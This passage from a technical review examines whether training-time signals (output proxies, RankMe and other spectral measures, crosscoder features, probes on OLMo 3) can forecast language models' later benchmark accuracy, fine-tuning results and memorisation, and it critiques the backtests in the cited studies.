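| SocialIQA | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Winogrande | 1.0 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| ARC Challenge | 2.2 | 13.1 | 7.1 |
| ARC Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.4 | 2.3 | 12.9 |
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| PIQA | 2.9 | 2.5 | 6.8 |
| Mean | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

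The proxies have a skill score of about 0.59 against loss and 0.56 against step count. They have the smallest error on only five of the ten tests, and on ARC Easy and OpenBookQA their error is much larger than that of the better baseline. But even choosing the better of the two baselines for each test in hindsight would give a mean error of 3.1 points, compared with 2.4 for the proxies.

The researchers also chose the proxies without using any information from after the cutoff. For each test, they fitted every candidate to the first half of the permitted checkpoints and kept the one that extrapolated best to the second half.

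It is less clear that the whole procedure is a forecast. Patel and colleagues don't specify in the main text whether they fed the fitted curves the loss and proxy values measured at the final checkpoint or values extrapolated from before step 80,000. If they used measured values, the experiment tests the conversion into accuracy but not the forecasting of the proxy. The step-count baseline avoids this ambiguity because the final step number is known in advance.

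A separate experiment suggests that the proxies themselves are easy to forecast. On six harder reasoning tests, the researchers fitted a power law to each chosen proxy up to step 350,000 and extended it to about four times as much training. The average error was 3% of the proxy's range over training. But they didn't forecast accuracy on these harder tests, and all the results come from training one model. The main comparison also lacks a baseline that assumes no change from the last value, so the proxies' advantage over that baseline is unknown.

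### Choosing a checkpoint to fine-tune

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model, training it further on examples of the work they want it to do, so the best checkpoint for them is the one that performs best after fine-tuning. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) framed this choice as predicting which of two models of the same size will be better after fine-tuning.

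Researchers made 50 variants of a 1-billion-parameter model by continuing its training on 100 billion tokens with different objectives, data mixes and filters. They then fine-tuned every variant on commonsense reasoning, answering questions with retrieved documents, and answering questions from memory. The 50 variants form 1,225 pairs.

Choosing the model with lower perplexity (the exponential of the loss) identified the better model in only 33% to 38% of pairs, depending on the task, compared with 50% for random guessing.

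The likely reason is the mix of training objectives. Some variants were trained to predict the next token, and others to fill in deleted stretches of text, which earlier research had found to help fine-tuning. Next-token perplexity favours the models trained on next-token prediction. When Zeng and colleagues measured perplexity on deleted stretches instead, it predicted the right model in 61% to 70% of pairs.

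The learned predictor combined two kinds of perplexity with three scores from tests that gave the model one or five worked examples. It was trained on pairs from 60% of the variants and tested on pairs from the other 40%, over 20 random splits. It was right in 75%, 73% and 75% of test pairs on the three tasks. Accuracy was near 50% for the fifth of pairs with the closest results and around 90% for the fifth with the largest differences.

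That is discouraging for anyone choosing between neighbouring checkpoints of one run, which tend to perform similarly. But the training objective normally stays the same throughout a run, so perplexity may be less misleading there. Zeng and colleagues used only final checkpoints and left intermediate ones to future research.

*No Second Run* (2026), a report from SII and Xinxu AI, tests intermediate checkpoints of a much larger model. The model has about 30 billion weights and a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks. The developers briefly fine-tuned 23 checkpoints and ranked them by score before and after. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.80 among the 13 earlier checkpoints but only 0.44 among the ten later ones. Between 8.1 and 11.5 trillion training tokens, the average score before fine-tuning hardly changed, while the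 average afterwards rose from 70.5 to 72.9. Among the ten later checkpoints, the one with the best score before fine-tuning came sixth afterwards.

Benchmark scores failed to pick the best checkpoint, but choosing the latest one would have worked in both groups. The report's scores give a Spearman correlation of 0.96 between training step and fine-tuned results in each group. An internal indicator could therefore beat the benchmark scores on these data and still predict less accurately than training step alone. Some of the disagreement between benchmark scores and fine-tuned results may be noise or a difference in what the tests measure, because the developers did not repeat the fine-tuning over several seeds and used different benchmarks before and after it.

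The latest checkpoint isn't always best. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) compares two checkpoints that were trained further on mathematics and then tested on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The checkpoint from 4.5 trillion tokens scored 36.3% and the one from 4.9 trillion scored 29.8%. The earlier checkpoint also beat the final ones. A small set of toy tests of generalisation had identified it, so in this case model outputs predicted the result better than token count did, although the comparison covers very few checkpoints.

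Other output measures have had mixed results. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) found that models' scores on widely used knowledge benchmarks correlated only weakly with their performance on HealthBench, a medical test, after fine-tuning. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) reports that three output measures ranked three base models in the same order as their coding scores after identical fine-tuning. This is modest evidence, because a random ranking of three models would be correct one time in six.

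Another model's results can be a better guide than the base model's own signals to which individual problems further training will help with. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) compared the gains on each problem across separate training runs from the same base model. For two base models, the gains of one existing fine-tuned checkpoint correlated at 0.52 and 0.34 with the gains of a new run, against 0.36 and 0.17 for the best signal from the base model. Part of the correlation between gains comes from shared noise, because a base model that was unlucky on a problem makes both gains look larger. With separate samples of the base model's answers, the correlations fell to 0.37 and 0.28 for the other checkpoint, against 0.28 and 0.16 for the base model signal. Another model's results can also serve as a baseline for the order in which a model learns its tasks.

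### Forecasting what a model will memorise

Memorisation forecasts have the longest history on public checkpoints. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) asked whether a developer could tell early that a model would memorise a sensitive passage. They counted a sequence as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens and always choosing the most probable next token, reproduced the following 32 exactly.

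"Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models" used the sequences that a partly trained Pythia model had memorised to forecast which sequences the fully trained model would memorise. Precision is the share of the forecast sequences that the fully trained model also memorised. Recall is the share of the fully trained model's memorised sequences that the forecast included. The paper also tested fully trained smaller models as predictors of what the 12-billion-parameter model would memorise.

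| Predictor of the finished 12B model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Finished 70M model | 0.956 | 0.197 |
| Finished 1.4B model | 0.926 | 0.554 |
| Finished 6.9B model | 0.884 | 0.795 |
| 12B model after 16% of training | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| 12B model after 45% of training | 0.913 | 0.641 |
| 12B model after 72% of training | 0.916 | 0.809 |
| 12B model after 86% of training | 0.943 | 0.916 |

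Suppose the finished model memorises 1,000 of the sequences. After 16% of training, the forecast would name about 545 sequences. It would be right about 500 of them and miss the other 500 that the finished model memorises. A developer worried about leaks cares most about the misses, so Biderman and colleagues regarded the results as largely negative. An earlier draft reported much higher recall for the partly trained models because of an error in the analysis code, so older summaries may repeat the wrong figures.

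This method carries the last value forward for each sequence. It predicts that the model will retain every sequence it has memorised and memorise no others. The high precision shows that the model forgets little of what it has memorised. Recall is low because a yes-or-no record of memorisation at the cutoff doesn't show which other sequences are close to being memorised. The within-run test covered only sequences that the earliest checkpoint had already seen, so the misses were not passages from later in the data.

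Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied the same problem with continuous measurements. They trained a linear classifier to separate 64 sequences that the finished model had memorised from 64 that it had not, using measurements from one checkpoint. The output baseline was the model's loss on the sequence. The additional features came from gradients, which describe how a small change to each weight would change the loss. One measured how sensitive the loss on the sequence is to changes in the weights. Others measured whether learning from other text moves the weights in a direction that helps or harms the model's memory of the sequence.

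At step 10,000, about 7% of the way through training, loss alone classified 84.4% of sequences correctly in the 1-billion-weight Pythia model. Adding the gradient features raised this to 90.6%. In the 6.9-billion-weight model, adding them raised accuracy from 77.3% to 88.3%. The combined classifier's skill score relative to loss alone is about 0.40 in the smaller model and 0.48 in the larger one. In the smaller model, the gradient features alone were less accurate than loss, at 75.0%, so they seem to supplement loss but can't replace it.

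These results are promising for internal measurements, but they amount to 8 and 14 extra sequences out of 128. The classifier also learned from labels showing what the finished model had memorised. Cross-validation kept each test sequence out of the fitting, but no such labels exist at step 10,000 of a new run. A real forecast would have to use classifier weights from an earlier run, which might not transfer. Both the baseline and the combined classifier had this advantage, so comparing them is still informative. Eichin and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept and say that computing their features for the whole training set is infeasible.

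### Tasks still at chance

The loss-to-accuracy sigmoid stops being useful when every checkpoint before the cutoff scores at chance. In the earlier four-option test, with k = 5 and a loss of 3.4 at the cutoff, a curve with its midpoint at a loss of 2.4 gives an accuracy of 0.255, and one with its midpoint at 2.0 gives 0.251. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance variation alone has a standard deviation of about 0.014, so the scores can't show which curve is right. If the loss later falls to 2.2, the first curve predicts an accuracy of 0.80 and the second predicts 0.45.

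Output probabilities can close part of this gap. Patel and colleagues used very small models to predict which of 25 training corpora would produce better models with 1 billion weights. Small models' test scores are often close to chance, and they predicted the better corpus well enough only when the small models used more than a tenth of the large model's training compute. The best proxy based on output probabilities ranked more than 85% of corpus pairs correctly with about a hundred-thousandth of the large model's compute. Chance-level accuracy is therefore a weak reason to examine hidden states.

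The cases are stronger where the outputs are also uninformative. Naidu and colleagues found intermediate results in hidden states while the loss was flat, and the gradient features in the memorisation study added information missing from the loss at the same checkpoint. Hard reasoning tests may be another such case, since Patel and colleagues haven't shown that their proxies forecast accuracy on them.

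Large training runs may offer further opportunities for backtesting. In *No Second Run*, the developers tracked how unevenly one layer distributed tokens among its sub-networks. The imbalance rose sharply between about 2.2 and 6 trillion tokens, while benchmark scores were still improving. The scores then largely levelled off. The developers suggest that the imbalance could serve as an early warning of such a plateau, but improvement slows late in almost any run, so a forecast from the step count might have predicted the same thing.

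## Spectral and sparse-feature measures described after training

Researchers have tracked two kinds of internal measurement through whole public training runs. Spectral measures summarise how a model's hidden states are spread across their dimensions. Sparse-feature methods split the hidden states into parts that a person can often name, such as a detector for plural nouns. Both reveal changes that are not visible in the loss curve, but most published work explains completed runs, which is much easier than forecasting.

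### RankMe and αReQ

Suppose a researcher runs a model on thousands of texts and records the last layer's hidden state at the end of each one. Each state is a list of d numbers, so together the states form a cloud of points in d dimensions. The cloud may spread evenly or stretch along a few directions. The eigenvalues of the states' covariance matrix give the cloud's variance along each of its main axes.

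RankMe converts the eigenvalues into an effective number of dimensions. If p_i is the i-th eigenvalue's share of their total, then

RankMe = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i).

Four equal shares give a RankMe of 4. Shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6, because most of the variance lies along one axis.

Some researchers apply the formula to the singular values of the matrix of hidden states instead. For centred data, these are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues, so the result is different. If the singular values have shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the eigenvalues have shares of about 0.94, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02. RankMe is then 2.6 when calculated from the singular values and 1.3 when calculated from the eigenvalues, so anyone reporting a backtest has to state which they used.

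αReQ measures how quickly the eigenvalues shrink. It is the exponent α that best fits the rule that the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to i^−α. With α = 1, the first four eigenvalues are in the ratio 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4. With α = 2, they are in the ratio 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16. If there were only four, RankMe would be about 3.5 in the first case and 2.4 in the second. The two measures therefore usually move in opposite directions.

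### The three phases

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) computed both measures on OLMo 2 and Pythia checkpoints. The loss fell almost steadily, but RankMe changed direction twice.

| Phase | RankMe | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Warmup | Falls quickly | Repetitive text that ignores the context |
| Entropy-seeking | Rises two- to threefold | Predictions increasingly match the statistics of short phrases |
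| Compression-seeking | Falls again | Answers to factual questions improve sharply |

The researchers used an ∞-gram model to measure the match with short phrases. It finds the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in the training data, then counts which tokens followed it there. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, this run was at most four tokens long in 72% of cases. The Spearman correlation between the ∞-gram model's probabilities and Pythia's rose during the entropy-seeking phase and peaked near its end. Most of the improvement in TriviaQA accuracy came afterwards. Accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, improved in both phases.

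Across the checkpoints of six models, SciQ accuracy correlated with RankMe at −0.62 to −0.89 and with αReQ at 0.54 to 0.84. The reported p-values are tiny, but they were calculated as if neighbouring checkpoints were independent. The relation between accuracy and RankMe also changes sign during the run, which is a bigger problem for forecasting. SciQ accuracy rises with RankMe in the entropy-seeking phase, then keeps rising while RankMe falls, so the negative correlation for the whole run doesn't hold within that phase.

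In a hypothetical run, RankMe rises from 100 to 200 by the cutoff while accuracy rises from 0.40 to 0.60. By the end of training, RankMe has fallen to 150 and accuracy has reached 0.80. Even if the forecaster knows the final RankMe, a straight line fitted to the data before the cutoff predicts an accuracy of only 0.50. The error is 0.30, compared with 0.20 for a forecast of no change, so the skill score is −0.5.

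Li and colleagues also intervened on the hidden states. Keeping only the ten directions with the most variance reduced Pythia-1B's SciQ accuracy from 0.838 to 0.225, about chance on a four-option test. Removing only those ten directions gave an accuracy of 0.849. The other five models gave similar results. The model's answers therefore depend on many weaker directions, which is a good reason to measure the whole spectrum. But the experiment doesn't show that a change in RankMe during training causes a change in ability.

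Their other experiments show how the phases could arise. In a small linear model, common outputs separate first and the hidden states expand. The rarer outputs then have to share the available dimensions, and variance concentrates in the strong directions because they grow fastest. The compression phase disappeared when the researchers made all outputs equally common, gave the model enough dimensions for every output, or replaced the usual loss with squared error. These controls support an explanation of the geometry but don't connect the geometry to question answering. The researchers call their findings primarily correlational.

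### What an observer at the cutoff could have known

An observer in the middle of training could not have identified the phase with confidence. They could recognise a peak in RankMe only after it had fallen for a while, and even then the fall might be temporary. Li and colleagues note that OLMo 2 7B may have gone through further expansions and compressions late in training. An observer who sees RankMe rising therefore can't tell whether this is the first expansion or a later one.

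The paper identifies the phases from the shape of the curves and gives no numerical rule for when a phase ends. It also gives no rule for predicting later accuracy from the phase, so there is no accuracy forecast to score.

Adding both rules would turn the description into a forecast. For example, an alarm could sound when RankMe has been at least 5% below its previous maximum for three consecutive checkpoints. Late in a Pythia run, where checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, the alarm would sound 2,000 steps after the first low reading. The forecaster would then predict the same gain in TriviaQA accuracy that followed the alarm in earlier runs. The baseline should include the match with the ∞-gram model, which levels off at about the same time and requires only output probabilities and the training text. If this match gives an equally early warning, measuring RankMe is unnecessary.

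By contrast, *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) set out a formula with no fitted parameters to predict another measure of effective dimension before computing the exact spectra of nine models from five outside families. It also used Pythia to fit a relation between prediction risk and agreement with human meaning judgements, then applied that relation to five OLMo checkpoints without refitting. Both tests check whether a relation transfers to other models, but neither predicts what a partly trained model will be able to do later.

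### RankMe as a predictor of emergence

*Anatomy of Capability Emergence* (Billa, 2026) came closer to a backtest. Billa trained five models, with 405,000 to 85 million weights, on eight tasks such as copying, sorting and multiplication. Each task had three difficulty levels, which gave 120 emergence times. Billa measured RankMe separately for each task on 200 examples, using the singular-value convention.

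RankMe collapsed during the first 200 steps to a minimum that depended on the task. Averaged over the five model sizes, this minimum was about 2 for modular arithmetic and about 4 for addition. On hard tasks, which took more than 1,000 steps to learn, RankMe changed before performance did in 75% to 100% of cases, depending on model size.

That figure is still retrospective. To decide which came first, Billa shifted one complete series against the other and found the shift with the strongest correlation. A forecaster wouldn't have the part of either series after the cutoff. Every task eventually emerged in every model, so the experiment also can't provide a false-alarm rate.

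Billa then used each task's early low point to predict the order in which the tasks would emerge, as a forecaster could. The correlation with the true order was between 0.57 and 0.90, but most of this came from separating easy tasks from hard ones, which anyone could do from the task descriptions. The low points put 78% of pairs of hard tasks in the right order, but only 27% of pairs of easy tasks, where guessing would give 50%. The figure for easy tasks may be partly an artefact, because most of them emerged within a few hundred steps and the checkpoints were 100 steps apart, so many emergence times were tied.

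A simple baseline does better on the hard tasks. Using Billa's emergence times for the middle difficulty level, we can predict the order in which tasks emerge in each model by copying the order from the next smaller model. This is right for 22 of 24 pairs, or 92%. The comparison is rough, since the 78% may cover other difficulty levels. The baseline also requires a finished run of a smaller model, and it fails whenever two tasks change places between sizes. An internal measure would be most useful for these reversals, but the RankMe prediction was right on only 26% of them.

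The initial collapse also appeared in Pythia, but the task-specific warnings did not appear consistently. Billa attributes this inconsistency to the test prompts. The small models were tested on prompts from the same distribution as their training data, whereas Pythia was trained on general text, which rarely looks like a test of analogies or arithmetic. The prompt sets were also small, and only 16 prompts tested learning from examples. For Pythia-2.8B, Billa used 17 checkpoints around a jump in arithmetic performance already known to occur near step 65,000, which a forecaster could not have known to choose in advance.

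### One dictionary for several checkpoints

A sparse autoencoder gives detail about what a model has learned, which a single number such as RankMe doesn't show. It is a small network that represents each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. Researchers can often interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. But if they fit a separate dictionary to each checkpoint, they have no direct way to tell which features in one dictionary correspond to those in another.

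A crosscoder avoids this problem by fitting one dictionary to several checkpoints at once. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used crosscoders to study how Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual model BLOOM learn subject–verb agreement. They chose versions with about 1 billion weights and fitted dictionaries of 16,384 features to the middle layer.

Let x_c be the hidden state that checkpoint c produces for a token. The crosscoder computes one list of feature activations, f, from all the checkpoints together, and uses it to reconstruct each checkpoint's hidden state:

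f = ReLU(Σ_c E_c x_c + b)

x̂_c = D_c f + b_c

E_c and D_c are the encoder and decoder matrices for checkpoint c. The terms b and b_c are constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the reconstruction errors while penalising active features, so that only a few are active at a time. If a feature's column in D_c is close to zero, the feature contributes little to reconstructing that checkpoint's hidden states.

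To find which features matter for the task, the researchers estimated each feature's indirect effect (IE). They took the log probability of the wrong verb form minus that of the right one, and estimated how much this difference would increase if they set the feature to zero. A positive effect means the feature helps the model predict the right form. Calculating the exact effect of every feature would take a lot of compute, so they used a gradient-based approximation.

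RelIE, the relative indirect effect, compares the sizes of these effects between checkpoints. For two checkpoints,

RelIE = |IE_late| / (|IE_early| + |IE_late|).

If a feature's effect is 0.02 at an early checkpoint and 0.08 at a late one, the late checkpoint's share of the effect is 0.8. With three checkpoints, the three shares add up to 1. In Pythia-1B, a feature that responds to "man" had shares of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46 at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens (the end of training). A feature for compound nouns had its whole effect at 4 billion tokens, and a feature for prepositions had 99% of its effect at the end of training.

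These shares are useful for describing a run, but they don't show the size or direction of an effect. Effects of 0.0002 and 0.0008 also give 0.8, and so can a feature that harms performance at both checkpoints. Bayazit and colleagues reduce the problem with size by studying only the ten features with the strongest effects at each checkpoint.

### How the dictionary leaks the future

The formula for f shows why a jointly fitted dictionary can't supply an early indicator. Suppose that for one feature the early checkpoint contributes 0.1 to the sum, the final checkpoint contributes 2.0, and the constant is −0.5, so the activation is 1.6. Without the final checkpoint, the sum would be −0.4 and the activation zero, so the feature appears in the early reconstruction only because of a hidden state from the end of training.

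The final checkpoint's hidden states influenced the early encoder during fitting, so leaving out that checkpoint's contribution when computing the activations would not remove all later information. The crosscoder was fitted to reconstruct the finished model as well, so its features may include a faint early pattern that a dictionary fitted at the time would have missed. RelIE also uses later information, because its denominator includes an effect from a later checkpoint.

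The choice of checkpoints leaks information too. Bayazit and colleagues first plotted accuracy and hidden-state similarity over the whole run, then chose checkpoints around the largest changes. For Pythia, they chose 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, because accuracy rose from about 50% to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion. This is a sensible way to study a known transition, and they don't present it as forecasting.

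In a backtest with a cutoff at 1 billion tokens (about step 512), a forecaster could fit the crosscoder only to Pythia's checkpoints at steps 64, 128, 256 and 512. They would have to use an earlier run to make every other choice, including the layer, the dictionary size and the strength of the penalty. The indicator could be the combined indirect effect of the ten strongest features at step 512, or the RelIE between steps 256 and 512. The forecaster would also use other runs to derive the rule for converting the indicator into an accuracy at, say, step 2,000.

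For a later cutoff, the forecaster would fit a new dictionary that includes the newly available checkpoints. Its features would be numbered differently, so the forecaster would have to match them to the old ones by comparing decoder directions, or use a total that requires no matching. Fitting a second crosscoder with the final checkpoint included would show how much the leak affects the forecast. If that crosscoder gives a skill score of 0.4 and the one fitted only on checkpoints up to the cutoff gives 0.1, most of the apparent skill came from information after the cutoff.

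A forecast whose dictionary is fitted only to checkpoints up to the cutoff would probably be weaker for two reasons. Very early hidden states are often hard to describe with sparse features, although Bayazit and colleagues found that their jointly fitted crosscoders reconstructed them well. The dictionary also can't contain a feature that forms after the cutoff, so the forecast has to rely on whatever precedes that feature.

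The baseline would also be strong. Accuracy had already started to rise by 1 billion tokens, so extending its trend might predict the rest of the rise. Moving the cutoff back to step 64 might not help, because Shirin Abkenar and colleagues found that Pythia's output probabilities began to favour correct word forms at around step 48.

### The same measure in small and large models

A forecaster who calibrates an indicator on small models has to assume that it means the same thing in large ones. *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* (Xu, 2026) reports a case where this assumption fails. Its measure, Subspace PGA, tests whether the distances between a layer's hidden states align with the directions that the output matrix uses. It compares this alignment with the alignment for random sets of directions of the same size and gives a z-score,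 the number of standard deviations by which the real alignment exceeds the random average. If random sets average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.02, a real alignment of 0.50 has a z-score of 10.

Across seven Pythia models and three from other families, the highest z-score in each model was between 9 and 24. But in Pythia models whose hidden states have 1,024 dimensions or fewer, the late layers gradually lost their alignment during training, even though the loss kept improving. Models with 2,048 dimensions or more kept it. In the small models, a few dominant directions had turned away from those the output matrix uses, and removing these dominant directions restored the alignment. According to Xu, neither spectral measures nor loss curves show this difference between small and large models.

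A falling late-layer score is therefore normal in a healthy small model but would be unusual in a large one. PolyPythias, the best public source of repeated runs, has only small models, the largest with 410 million weights and 1,024 dimensions. An alarm calibrated on these runs to ignore falling alignment might miss a real fault in a larger model. Pythia has no model between 1,024 and 2,048 dimensions, so its checkpoints can't show at what width the pattern changes or whether the change is gradual.

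The scale result needs confirmation, because Xu's later rewrite of the paper, *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, does not compare small and large models over training in its main text. It leaves tracking during training to future work. The rewrite does give a reason to be careful with measures based on distance, because it shows that two hidden states can be close together and still lead to different predictions. In ten models, Xu changed the final hidden state along the directions that the output matrix amplifies least. These changes moved the scores for possible next tokens less than random changes of the same length did, but they altered the model's prediction several times as much. For example, after "She poured the milk into the", a small shift between "cup" and "glass" can reverse the prediction, while the same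 shift between two implausible words has almost no effect.

Choosing comparable layers in models of different sizes is difficult. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) tracked features across Pythia checkpoints and tested groups of long-lived ones by removing them together. Layer 11 contributed such features in the 410M model but none in the 160M model. Counting from zero, layer 11 is the last layer of the smaller model and near the middle of the larger one, so relative depth may be a better way to match layers than layer number.

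The training recipe can change a spectral measure even when model size stays the same. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) compared 108 OLMo-style models trained under controlled variations. The best models often had an output matrix with a high effective rank, but there were exceptions, and settings such as batch size changed the rank. Low rank accompanied late deterioration in small models but did not cause it. Some low-rank models did not deteriorate, so treating low rank as a warning sign would have produced false alarms.

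Li and colleagues found that RankMe rose during supervised fine-tuning and fell during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. After reinforcement learning, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than its starting point when both had 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when both had 256. A forecaster therefore has to fix the scoring rule, including the number of attempts, before deciding whether a fall in RankMe predicts better or worse performance.

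## Probes trained on early OLMo 3 checkpoints

RankMe reduces a checkpoint's hidden states to one number, and the forecaster has to find a rule that converts it into an accuracy. A probe can instead learn from data how to predict accuracy from the hidden states. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict, from a checkpoint's hidden states for a benchmark question, how often the model would answer that question correctly. Their probes trained on early checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B still worked on much later ones.

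The probe can make predictions about a later checkpoint only after that checkpoint exists and someone has run the question through it, so this is not a successful backtest.

### What the probe predicts and how it works

The target is a pass rate. For each question, the researchers sampled several answers from the checkpoint and recorded the share that were correct:

pass rate = (number of correct answers) / n

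For pretraining checkpoints, the pass rate is the fraction of n = 8 sampled answers that are correct, so six correct answers give a pass rate of 0.75. This estimates the probability that a single sampled answer is correct, often called pass@1. The estimate is coarse, with a standard deviation of about 0.18 if the true probability is 0.5.

The questions came from six benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K and MATH (mathematics), BBH (reasoning puzzles), and HumanEval and MBPP (programming). The researchers trained the probe on some questions from each benchmark and tested it on others.

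The main design is the submodel probe, a small language-model-style network that runs alongside the large one. The large model first reads the prompt once, without writing an answer, and produces hidden states H₁, H₂ and so on, one set per layer. Layer k of the probe then combines the output of the probe's previous layer, Z_{k−1}, with the large model's hidden states at the matching layer:

Z_k = Decoder_k(Z_{k−1} + W_k H_k)

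The matrix W_k maps the large model's hidden states to the probe's smaller width. Decoder_k is an ordinary transformer layer, which lets information pass between tokens. After the last layer, the probe computes a weighted sum of the entries in its state at the prompt's final token and applies a sigmoid to get the predicted pass rate, between 0 and 1.

Training adjusts the probe and the matrices W_k to reduce the squared error, while the large model's weights stay fixed. If the probe predicts 0.60 for a question with a pass rate of 0.75, the squared error is 0.0225.

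### The comparison at step 800,000

Liu and colleagues compared the submodel probe with three alternatives. The loss baseline predicts the pass rate from the model's loss on the prompt, using a straight-line fit. The linear baseline fits a separate linear regression to each layer's hidden states and averages the predictions. The LoRA probe adds small trainable corrections to the large model's weight matrices so that the model outputs a pass rate instead of text.

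They used AUROC to measure how well each predictor ranked solved questions above unsolved ones, counting a question as solved if its pass rate was at least 0.5. These are the averages over the six benchmarks, with each predictor trained and tested on the checkpoint from step 800,000:

| Predictor | AUROC | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the prompt | 0.580 | 0.150 |
| Linear | 0.581 | 0.142 |
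| LoRA probe | 0.676 | 0.134 |
| Submodel probe | 0.789 | 0.105 |

The submodel probe had a squared-error skill score of 0.30 against the loss baseline and 0.26 against the linear baseline. It had the highest AUROC on every benchmark.

The baselines are weak, though. The loss on a prompt measures how predictable the wording of the question is, which has little to do with whether the model can solve it. On MMLU, this baseline had an AUROC of 0.459, worse than guessing. The output measures of Patel and colleagues, which use the model's probabilities on a correct solution, would have been much stronger baselines. Averaging the linear probes' predictions over all layers also puts them at a disadvantage, because a poor layer counts as much as a good one. The usual practice is to choose the best layer using separate validation questions.

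The average also gives each benchmark equal weight, although HumanEval has 64 test problems and MMLU has about 14,000. The probe's AUROC on HumanEval was 0.916, the highest of the six, but its standard error would be about 0.04 if the model solved half of the problems. Liu and colleagues give no error bars. They attribute the low AUROC on MMLU, 0.674, to a shortage of training data, but this can't be the whole explanation, because they used 10,000 training questions for MMLU and only 100 for HumanEval.

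### The transfer test

For the transfer test, the researchers trained a probe on one checkpoint, then applied the frozen probe to later checkpoints. The table gives average AUROC on OLMo 3 7B.

| Probe trained at step | Submodel, same checkpoint | Submodel, last checkpoint | LoRA, same checkpoint | LoRA, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.764 | 0.751 | 0.674 | 0.568 |
| 800,000 | 0.789 | 0.773 | 0.676 | 0.627 |
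| 1,400,000 | 0.771 | 0.778 | 0.674 | 0.632 |

The submodel probe trained at step 200,000 lost very little performance over the next 1.2 million or more steps. On the last pretraining checkpoint, it scored 0.027 below a probe trained at step 1.4 million. The LoRA probe deteriorated much more. Liu and colleagues explain that its corrections were fitted to particular weights, which then changed.

The submodel result also holds for other models. On Apertus-8B, another model with public checkpoints, a probe trained at step 400,000 had an AUROC of 0.743 at step 2,627,000. On the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, a probe trained at step 100,000 scored 0.747 at step 656,000, and one trained at step 600,000 scored only 0.010 higher.

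These results show that a probe can keep ranking questions usefully for most of a training run. They do not establish either of Liu and colleagues' conclusions, that the relation between hidden states and correctness is "an invariant property of the model architecture" and that an early probe can "reliably forecast" later performance.

### Transfer of a probe is not a forecast of a model

At step 200,000, a forecaster could train the probe and measure its accuracy on the current checkpoint. They could not use it to predict how well the finished model would do on GSM8K, because the probe would need the finished model's hidden states as input. Once those exist, the forecaster could test the finished model directly.

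Liu and colleagues set a cutoff for training the probe but none for the hidden states it reads. Each prediction about a later checkpoint uses that checkpoint's own hidden states, so it is a nowcast rather than a forecast. If the frozen probe still works on later checkpoints, that is useful to know about the probe, but it doesn't show that early hidden states can forecast later capabilities.

The probe needs to be checked with more than AUROC, which depends only on the order of its predictions. The Apertus results include squared errors, which also reflect whether the predictions are too high or too low. The probe trained at step 400,000 had a squared error of 0.080 on its own checkpoint and 0.138 on the last one, at step 2,627,000. A probe trained on the last checkpoint had an error of 0.109 there, so part of the increase came from the questions becoming harder to predict and the rest from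 the earlier probe being out of date. Training the probe later did not reliably reduce the error. The probe from step 1,194,000 had an error of 0.160 on the last checkpoint, higher than that of the probe from step 400,000.

In a separate experiment, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a probe while reinforcement learning trained a model on a coding reward. The frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792, so about half of the frozen probe's decline came from using an old probe on a changed model. Anyone relying on a frozen probe should occasionally check it against a sample of the model's actual answers.

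### Hard questions tend to stay hard

A simpler explanation for the high AUROC on later checkpoints is that the probe has learned to recognise hard questions. Some questions are harder than others for almost any model, so such a probe will rank questions fairly well at every checkpoint, whatever the model has learned in between.

Suppose four questions have pass rates of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at an early checkpoint, and 1.0, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 at a late one. A predictor that repeats the early pass rates has an AUROC of 1, because it gives the three questions solved at the late checkpoint higher values than the one that isn't. But it predicts an average pass rate of 0.475 when the true average is 0.75, so it misses all of the model's improvement between the two checkpoints.

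The submodel probe is well suited to learning a question's difficulty from its text. Its lowest layer receives the large model's token embeddings, which represent the question's words before the large model processes them, and its transformer layers can combine information from different words. It could therefore act as a text classifier that doesn't use the large model's processing.

A question's text alone can reveal a lot about its difficulty. In *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026), a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small text-reading model, explained 65% of the variance in difficulty on BBH-structured and 36% on GSM8K, though difficulty on WinoGrande was hard to predict. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) also trained a model to predict difficulty from a question's content, using 22 benchmarks and 172 language models. The probe study used both BBH and GSM8K, where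 a text-only predictor has a good chance of doing well.

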